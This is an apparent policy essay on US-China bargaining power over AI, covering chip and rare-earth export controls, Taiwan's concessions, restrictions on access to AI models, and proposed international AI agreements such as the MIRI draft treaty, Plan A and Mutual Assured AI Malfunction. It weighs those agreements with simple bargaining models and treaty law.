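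The United States could weaken its own position by pushing too hard. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% now, according to estimates in the Hindustan Times. The bill would give Chinese factories another reason to switch to domestic tools. If that switch succeeds, the United States and the Netherlands will have little left to withhold.

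### Taiwan pays in factories

TSMC's chip factories give Taiwan a chokepoint at least as strong as the Dutch one. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and the prospect of American help to deter a Chinese attack. The United States could hurt Taiwan with tariffs alone. In April 2025 Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, which he lowered to 20% that August.

The US government wanted Taiwanese companies to make more chips in the United States. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that America produce half the chips it needed and buy the other half from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her government would not agree to such a split.

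The two governments announced a deal in January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of investment in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the United States lowered its tariff to 15% and agreed that Taiwanese chipmakers building American factories could import set quantities of chips free of any special chip tariff. Taiwan avoided a formal 50–50 split, but it made large commitments to reduce a tariff that was less than a year old.

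The United States still aims to expand its share of chip manufacturing after the deal. On 3 December Trump predicted that the country would have almost 50% of the business by the end of his term, and he credited his tariffs (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Neenan adds that AI investment and a 2022 law subsidising chip factories also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of the construction the pressure caused.

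Taiwan's concession also weakens its future bargaining power, because each advanced factory in Arizona reduces the harm the United States would suffer if it lost access to the factories in Taiwan. In Powell's terms, the concession itself shifts power, as ceding the Golan Heights would. If Washington comes to need Taiwan less, it could ask for more next time or take fewer risks to defend Taiwan. The shift should be slow, though, because factories take years to build and TSMC still does most of its advanced work at home. Taiwan may also have judged that a friendlier American government was worth more than a few years of extra leverage.

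### China's rare earths

China has resisted American pressure much better than the Netherlands or Taiwan. It trails in frontier AI and advanced chips, but in 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and produced 91% of the refined supply, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Carmakers, chip companies and weapons manufacturers need these materials.

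China used this leverage in stages. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after President Biden expanded restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths after President Trump announced new tariffs. These measures showed American companies how much they depended on Chinese supplies, but both governments kept adding restrictions.

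On 29 September 2025 the United States announced a rule that would extend its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader controls. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* explains that a company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1% of it. Like the United States under its foreign direct product rule, China was now claiming authority over factories in other countries.

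Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He carried out neither threat. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce.

| | Suspended or reduced after Busan | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| China | The October 2025 controls, the 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and a 24% tariff | Licences for seven rare earths, the ban on exports for US military use, and a 10% tariff |
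| United States | The rule on majority-owned subsidiaries, higher "reciprocal" tariffs, and 10 percentage points of other tariffs | Its ban on selling China the best AI chips, and most existing tariffs |

(The American concessions come from Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*.)

China's leverage stopped new pressure and reduced some tariffs, but it did not remove the restriction that matters most for frontier AI. Trump said after the meeting that China still could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's most advanced. He later allowed some sales of the older H200 under licence. In November 2026 he suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the best.

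This fits the opening example, in which B's mineral raised the most B could get because A had more to lose from a cut-off. China used its minerals to make American pressure harmful to the United States, which then paused part of that pressure. But the United States presumably values its lead in AI far more than one blacklist rule, so the same minerals won China less on chips. A government that expected superintelligence soon might value that lead even more.

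The truce may also have discouraged new chip controls. ChinaTalk observed in 2026 that Washington had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, after updating them every year under Biden. Fear of losing rare earths is one explanation, and lobbying is another. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier bill on chip exports. Shortly before travelling to meet Xi, Trump said of tougher limits, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," which gives some support to the rare earths explanation.

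### A truce that both sides keep testing

The two governments soon disagreed about what China had promised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would effectively eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China kept the licences it had introduced in April 2025, so its officials could still slow deliveries without openly breaking the truce. In the first half of 2026, its rare-earth exports to the United States were about 20% below their 2022–24 average, according to customs data reported by the Ukrainian site 24tv. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) noted that the two sides gave different accounts of the next steps on rare earths after a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

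In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former American official told The National that some in the government thought China had promised too much and delivered too little. The two sides still extended the truce on 9 November, but only for two months, to 10 January 2027.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Those five countries now need American approval for some of their data centres because of a dispute between the United States and China.

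China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans the next day for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. Each side seems to believe it can add some pressure without ending the truce. One of them could easily be wrong, since neither knows exactly what the other will tolerate.

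China's leverage may not last. From 1 January 2027, American law bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare-earth magnets. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) complains that manufacturers are still asking for delays, although Congress first passed such requirements in the defence bill for 2019. The slow progress suggests that a chokepoint can last despite years of warnings. China is also trying to end its dependence on American chips, and Bessent said in November that it was ordering few H200s because it was building its own chips. If the United States replaces Chinese magnets before China replaces American chips, China will have to accept worse terms than it got at Busan.

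The MATCH Act could make a later deal harder by putting chip controls into law. At Busan, Trump could trade away the rule on Chinese subsidiaries because his own administration had written it. He could not do the same with restrictions that only Congress could repeal. China would then have less to gain from relaxing its own controls, and the United States would lose one of the most useful concessions it could offer in an agreement on AI.

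### Cutting off access to models

Until June 2026, US restrictions on AI exports applied almost entirely to chips and the machines that make them. A rule from the end of Biden's term had briefly covered model weights, but Trump rescinded it. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes the June 2026 action as the first time a government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

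On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get American approval before letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July.

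Lutnick's order came days after Trump signed an executive order on AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licences. The legal basis for Lutnick's order was doubtful, because Congress wrote the export-control laws to govern transfers of sensitive technology, and he was applying them to people who merely used a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worried about what the government might do next.

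According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress later called the result de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in October.

Foreign users had no chance to bargain, because Washington wanted nothing from their governments in return for restoring access to the models. A Japanese company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access because of a dispute between the American government and a company in San Francisco. Countries that rely on American models are more exposed than countries that have bought American chips, because access to a remote model can be cut off the same day, while chips keep working after an export ban.

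The order also hurt the United States more than a precise cut-off would have. American companies lost access to the models too, and Anthropic lost sales. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the US government could later cut off a single country without affecting Americans. That threat would be much easier to believe, and it would more closely resemble coercion in the bargaining models, since the government could offer to restore access in return for a concession.

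Users may protect themselves by switching to other suppliers. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the government could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). That fear undermines Trump's policy of helping American companies sell AI abroad. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models. However, the outside-option principle implies that a foreign government gains bargaining power only if a Chinese model is good enough for its purposes. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents could probably switch quite easily, but one that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its power grid might have no good substitute.

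### Who has a say in the AI talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI directly. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and at a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help if, for example, an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing needed to know whether the United States had ordered the attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts welcomed the new working groups.

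The channel's usefulness will depend on details. An investor interviewed by AFP for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

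After that meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that used AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included this in a written statement ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI). An oral understanding with no definitions or inspections gives each side little to rely on. It may still be a sensible first step, because neither side gives up much.

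Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a cap on AI training. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence may also make Trump reluctant to accept limits.

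Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who set up the AI dialogue, also handle the trade dispute. That makes it easier for China to ask for concessions on chips or tariffs in return for cooperation on AI, and for Washington to ask for concessions on rare earths. No other government takes part, so the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which are essential to chipmaking, can influence the talks only through their separate relations with Washington and Beijing.

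In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly, where every country has a seat, voted 117 to two to appoint a scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. An American diplomat objected that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The defeat did the United States little harm because the panel cannot restrict American companies.

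The panel's first report came out in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

States divided more evenly in November over a draft resolution from Russia, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise it, the Russian site CNews reports. It does not cover military uses. A UN committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided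 vote* (2026). The General Assembly is due to consider it in December, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding, so even a large majority could not make the United States share a model.

The preparations for Geneva suggest what many of these countries would ask for in a treaty. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals submitted written views, and most groups put safety first. Governments were the only group to prioritise building countries' ability to use and develop AI, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A leading state that offered them only protection from dangerous AI would therefore not be offering what they asked for first.

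## Published plans for an AI agreement and the role they give to force

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a draft agreement on frontier AI, so the detailed plans come from researchers. MIRI drafted a full treaty in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, set out Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down together and each can destroy the other's new data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had suggested in 2025 that states could do without a treaty. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any project that threatened to give a rival a decisive advantage.

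| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is allowed | The United States and China, each with a veto | Each country regulates its own companies, and governments bargain over disputes | Each state decides what it will tolerate |
| What other states receive | Monitored use of AI chips, and protection from superintelligence | Data centres, access to AI models and a share of the wealth | No promised benefits |
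| What happens to a state that refuses | No AI chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | No new AI chips, with other penalties left open | Sabotage, if its project looks threatening |

### Two governments with a veto each

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Members would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (16 were worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

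An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would set policy and the budget, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries in the agreement could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the two council members could amend the agreement without them. Inspectors from both council countries would have to approve every mid-sized training run in person. An Indian university that wanted to train a medical model of that size would therefore need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, unless the council had allowed an exemption.

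Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that these two countries dominate AI and that a small council can act quickly. They would consider adding states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and leave the choice to negotiation. By that standard, the Netherlands might get a seat because of ASML, while Kenya probably would not. Taiwan could stay outside the treaty but declare itself bound by it and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

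Another version of the treaty sets the same training limits but divides power very differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The draft creates a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. A simple majority settles most questions, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. A small state would prefer the larger council, but it is hard to see why a government that could coerce most of the others would let them outvote it.

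### Protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a member take "protective actions" against any state, signatory or not, if it has credible evidence that the state is moving towards superintelligence. The member should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb AI hardware. It would have to announce its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the threat as a pretext to annex territory or overthrow a government.

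These rules would be better than none, but the council's two members, the United States and China, could probably escape them. The council reviews each protective action but acts only by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil, the council apparently could not find the strike disproportionate without an American vote. Either country could also block a special inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the two countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services. Each could take protective action against the other without the council's permission.

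Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified protective action. This would weaken B in the earlier example, in which A's coercion works 90% of the time and costs A 5 points:

1. Suppose 3 of those 5 points come from retaliation. If B has promised not to retaliate, A loses only 2.
2. B has also moved its chips into declared facilities, which makes them easier to disable. Suppose this raises A's chance of success to 95%.
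3. The most B can get in a later dispute falls from 10 + 5 = 15 points to 5 + 2 = 7.

B gives up about half of its future bargaining power by signing, so it should ask for something valuable in return and preferably receive it before moving the chips.

The draft is vague about what B would get. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But countries that stay out would lose the right to own large chip clusters at all, so part of the benefit of joining is avoiding a penalty that the treaty creates. As with the WTO, a country might sign gladly and still be worse off than before anyone proposed the treaty. This would be less likely if the country sincerely feared superintelligence, because it would then greatly value a halt in the United States and China.

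### Plan A makes force expensive

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors see a 5–20% chance of something like it happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, companies would keep developing AI, but in monitored data centres, and would have to publish their research methods. AI would reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there while researchers worked on safety. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

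The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would start with far more compute than the old one. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Each country's chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The United States could also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could put its own in Canada. Seizing or bombing them there would be less likely to start a nuclear war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

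Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that he wants any country that destroys compute to suffer heavy losses itself, because otherwise governments might threaten to do it over a tariff. In the bargaining models, those losses would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to coercion.

The drawback is that governments may tolerate more serious violations as the deal becomes more painful to end. Suppose the United States starts a banned project, and China can stop it only by triggering the destruction of both countries' new compute. China would lose 30 points by doing so and 100 points if the project went badly, so it acts only if it thinks the project is more than 30% likely to go badly. A few years later, China depends more on AI and would lose 60 points if the compute were destroyed. It now tolerates any project it considers less than 60% likely to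 go badly.

Kokotajlo accepts that a future president could believe American companies have found a safe path to superintelligence and let them proceed. Other governments could be unconvinced but do nothing because they think things will probably be fine. He thinks this would still be much safer than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to examine the technology in public.

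Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is more pessimistic. Under nuclear deterrence, Russia does not attack the United States because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, since China would lose its own. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By then these could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that a government would accept such losses, because Nvidia's lobbying was enough to make the United States loosen its chip export controls.

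If nobody carried out the threat of force, the result could be worse than having no deal. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates, in which compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes AI systems improve themselves roughly five times faster. A leap to superintelligence that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so the other side might not have time to decide whether to carry out the threat.

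Forethought proposes first stopping the construction of new data centres and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but his main worry is that governments cannot undo advances in algorithms the way they can destroy a data centre. Stopping construction would still help bargaining, because neither country would have to keep threatening to wreck its own economy.

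### Disputes that bargaining clout would settle

Plan A describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it, which American regulators consider dangerous but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries would ban practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

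*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that it is only half an agreement because it explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point. Governments usually sign agreements to get something more predictable than a contest of strength, as WTO members did when they accepted rules for trade disputes. Without rules for settling disagreements, Chinese or American leaders might not want to make their economies so vulnerable. The critique also argues that such rules would probably be hard to add, since any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

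Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He also argued that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present, because everyone could see what research was happening. That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point, but such a deal would give weaker states more information without increasing their influence.

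Under the MIRI draft, larger training runs may use only techniques on an approved list. In the same dispute, the United States could keep the new technique off that list, and the Chinese company would have to wait until both governments agreed. Under Plan A, the company could continue until someone put enough pressure on China. A rule that favours caution when governments disagree would reduce the need for threats, but it would also let either country block useful research for selfish reasons.

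### Can verification make a deal acceptable?

Even if the United States and China could each see everything the other did, they might not agree on how to share the gains. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. This would make the deal attractive to Beijing but might lead Washington to reject it. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

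Suppose the United States and China have 100 points at stake. A race is worth 60 to the United States and 20 to China, and the other 20 are lost to the risk of disaster. A slowdown saves those 20 points. If each country cares only about its own total, they can agree on any division that gives the United States at least 60 and China at least 20. But suppose each cares only about its lead over the other. The United States is 40 points ahead in the race, so it will accept no less than 70 of the 100 points, and China will accept no less than 30. The only possible division is 70 to 30, which leaves the lead unchanged, so neither country gains anything it cares about, even with perfect verification.

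Governments presumably care about both. A president who thought superintelligence could kill everyone would have little reason to worry about a relative loss, but one who saw AI as an ordinary industry might worry mainly about that. So Friedman's objection is strongest if governments remain sceptical of the danger.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he has no strong opinion about which concessions each side should make, and that a version less generous to China might also work. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. China currently seems to believe that waiting favours it, but he expects it to become more interested in a deal if it realises that it will not catch up.

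### Observers, hosts and chipmakers

Contributors to Plan A differ about how much other countries matter. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes these countries as observers with almost no real vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI models and a share of future wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

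Friedman argues that countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The chip disputes since 2022 partly support him. The United States had to negotiate with the Dutch and the Taiwanese, but it usually got much of what it wanted.

Kokotajlo's account gives other countries more power than Alexander's does. He points out that a country like Mongolia could seize or destroy the data centres on its territory, so putting them there would be a huge concession. Mongolia could also ask to own some of them. A host would need to use this power carefully, though, because the United States might want to act first if the host looked likely to side with China. Friedman warns that such exposed and valuable sites could invite seizure or sabotage.

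Plan A could greatly benefit countries other than the United States and China. Forethought reports that under the plan they would have 45% of the world's compute by 2040. If the two powers destroyed everything built since the deal began, the other countries' share would fall to 12% of a much smaller total. Those countries would have a strong interest in preserving the deal but little say in whether it lasted.

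Their influence could grow if one of them reached the frontier. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, the United States could no longer stop a European project without China's help. Forethought worries that China and Europe might even cooperate on a project that the United States could not stop. A design that deters two countries may therefore fail with three, and Plan A encourages others to catch up.

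### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes Plan A's destruction of compute as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Plan A, countries agree beforehand to make their data centres vulnerable, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are vulnerable already. They think a state has good reason not to make an aggressive bid for dominance, because it would face anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres.

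This arrangement offers weaker states the least of the three. It is mutual only between countries that can sabotage each other. A middle power without strong cyber forces or long-range missiles could be targeted and would have no way to respond. No one would be obliged to give it chips, models or a vote.

It may not work well between great powers either. Apart from the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, a government would have trouble knowing when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that an AI project is about to become decisive. A discussion responding to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* covered this weakness in Plan A, under which a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, those experts would also have to work without inspections.

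Hendrycks and his co-authors answered some of their critics in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. They explained that their chip controls aim to keep large amounts of compute away from rogue states and non-state groups, because threats do not reliably deter such groups. Powerful states should want each other to keep track of their chips, just as the United States wants Russia to know where its nuclear material is. This is a good reason for the great powers to cooperate against terrorists, but it doesn't help either of them recognise a rival's dangerous project.

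They also concede that superintelligence would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence to give one state complete power over the world, which they call a high bar. A nuclear-armed government that shared this view would have less reason to fear a rival's AI or to risk war by sabotaging it.

If sabotage only delays projects, both sides may end up preferring a treaty. Suppose A loses 5 points each time it attacks, and each attack sets B back by a year. A would lose 30 points by holding B back for six years, so a verified six-year halt would be worth up to 30 points to A. B could therefore ask for much more than if a single attack ended its project for good.

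### Coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of technology, uses the term "coercive cooperation" for pressure that leads to a deal that benefits both sides. The idea is plausible because governments sometimes misjudge their own interests. Suppose we score outcomes for two states, A and B, in points. An AI race would leave A with 50 and B with 20, while an agreement to slow down would give them 60 and 25. B's leaders underestimate the danger and expect 30 points from racing, so they refuse the agreement. A then threatens to cut off B's supply of chips, which would leave B with 10. B signs the agreement and gets 25, which is 5 more than it would have got from the race.

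But A could use the same threat to demand a deal worth only 12 points to B. B would sign that too, since 12 is better than 10, even though B would have been better off if A had left it alone. To tell whether coercion has produced cooperation, we have to compare the deal with what B would have had without the threat, because almost any deal looks good compared with the threatened punishment.

Terms that also bind the stronger state are one sign that its pressure is meant to secure cooperation. In Plan A's imagined dispute, Xi accepts a ban that applies to American companies too. The MIRI draft would stop superintelligence projects in both the United States and China. But it would also bind smaller members to later amendments they had no vote on, so a state that signed under threat could end up bound by terms nobody had mentioned at the time.

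Pressure can also make a deal harder to verify. Kokotajlo thinks American chip controls have probably reduced the chance of an agreement with China, mainly because they led to smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove that none are in a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### What the law says about pressure

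The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main international rules on treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty between the United States and China not to build superintelligence would therefore not bind India.

Under the MIRI draft, members can agree not to retaliate against each other for protective actions, but a country that never signed has made no such promise and keeps its ordinary right not to be attacked. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of AI may require action in advance. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and most international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is still distant. It would be very difficult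 to defend using force against a training run that might produce something dangerous in a year.

The Security Council offers a firmer legal route. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member. The United States and China both have permanent seats, so if they agreed on a treaty, they could ask the council to impose some of the treaty's limits on countries that had not signed. Scher and colleagues point to the sanctions the council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes, and each could demand something in return for its vote.

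Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If A told B to accept limits on AI or lose its data centres to an air strike, B could later argue that the treaty had never bound it. Countries that signed the MIRI draft could make the same argument, since they would know when they signed that members claimed a right to bomb hold-outs. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on whether such a strike was lawful self-defence under Article 51.

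Unlike an unlawful threat of force, economic pressure does not make a treaty void under the usual reading of Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, though some lawyers argue that extreme pressure should. During the negotiations, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political coercion. Western governments objected, partly because so many treaties involve some such pressure. The conference left this coercion out of the article and condemned it in a separate declaration. If a state leading in AI got B to sign an agreement by threatening to cut off B's chips, the signature would therefore probably remain valid.

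This makes the law much less useful to weaker states than it may first seem. It forbids the form of coercion that is already the most dangerous to use, but places few limits on the form that American and Chinese officials actually use over AI. Even where Article 52 clearly applied, B might have nobody to enforce it. The rule would mainly help B explain to other governments why it was leaving the agreement, once it was strong enough to leave.

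### How each plan could end

An agreement on AI should end, or at least loosen, once it is safe to continue AI development. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly explain how one member can leave. The United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement.

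Finke proposes a five-year agreement on AI. During that time, a new organisation would work out when to raise the limits on training, and would have to consider rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that, so the other members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

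The five-year deadline would favour the state that expected to do best in a new race. It could refuse to renew the agreement unless the others offered it better terms. Companies could also stockpile chips shortly before the limits expired. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members might be enough to approve the next stage. This would prevent a small state from holding out for more, but would also leave it with much less influence over when the limits ended.

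The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits after researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and experts agree that their methods work. Both council members, the United States and China, would have to consent, so either could keep the limits in place for as long as it wanted. The agreement's other members could not end them, even if they were convinced that AI had become safe.

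Leaving would be difficult for most countries. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face protective actions if it later worked towards superintelligence. The agreement would be close to self-enforcing for small states, which would gain almost nothing by leaving. But it is hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the two great powers could install kill switches in each other's clusters. This would give the draft the same safeguard as Plan A, but in both cases it is uncertain whether anyone would use the switches.

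Finke warns that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. A middle power that would lose its chips if it left openly might prefer to stay and cheat, especially if it had joined under pressure and never believed that the limits were necessary.

Plan A would end when AI systems became safe enough to build superintelligence, projected for 2040. Alexander gives several reasons not to plan for a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them could gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a university's computers might be enough. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within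 ten years.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has no process for deciding that AI has become safe. A state that solved every technical problem could still expect sabotage, because a rival would fear a safe superintelligence under someone else's control at least as much as an unsafe one. The arrangement would last only until one side hid or defended its data centres well enough to finish its project.

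## Proposals for giving weaker states more leverage

Most published plans for an AI agreement would give countries other than the United States and China some benefits but few votes. Several researchers have asked how these countries could bargain for more. In the running example, A's coercion works 90% of the time and A loses 5 points by trying it, so B can get at most 15 of the 100 points at stake. Each proposal is meant to change the bargain in one of four ways.

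| What changes | Example | Most B can get |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A succeeds 90% of the time and loses 5 points | 15 |
| Coercion hurts A more | A loses 15 points | 25 |
| Coercion is less likely to work | A succeeds 75% of the time | 30 |
| B offers something force cannot take | B's willing help adds 10 points | 25 |
| A binds itself in advance | A cannot reopen the deal once it is stronger | 15, but B can count on keeping it |

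When B's help adds 10 points, the two states have 110 to divide. A still needs only the 85 it could get by coercion, which leaves up to 25 for B.

### Chips for access, with China as the alternative

Tom Davidson of Forethought has written a plan for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. But China could still develop superintelligence first, so the United States needs its allies' chips, machines and diplomatic support. Davidson wants the allies to trade these for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for the allies' armed forces.

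The allies also need an alternative if the United States refuses, and Davidson thinks China is the only realistic one. He proposes that they sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if China offers its models and the United States does not. He admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

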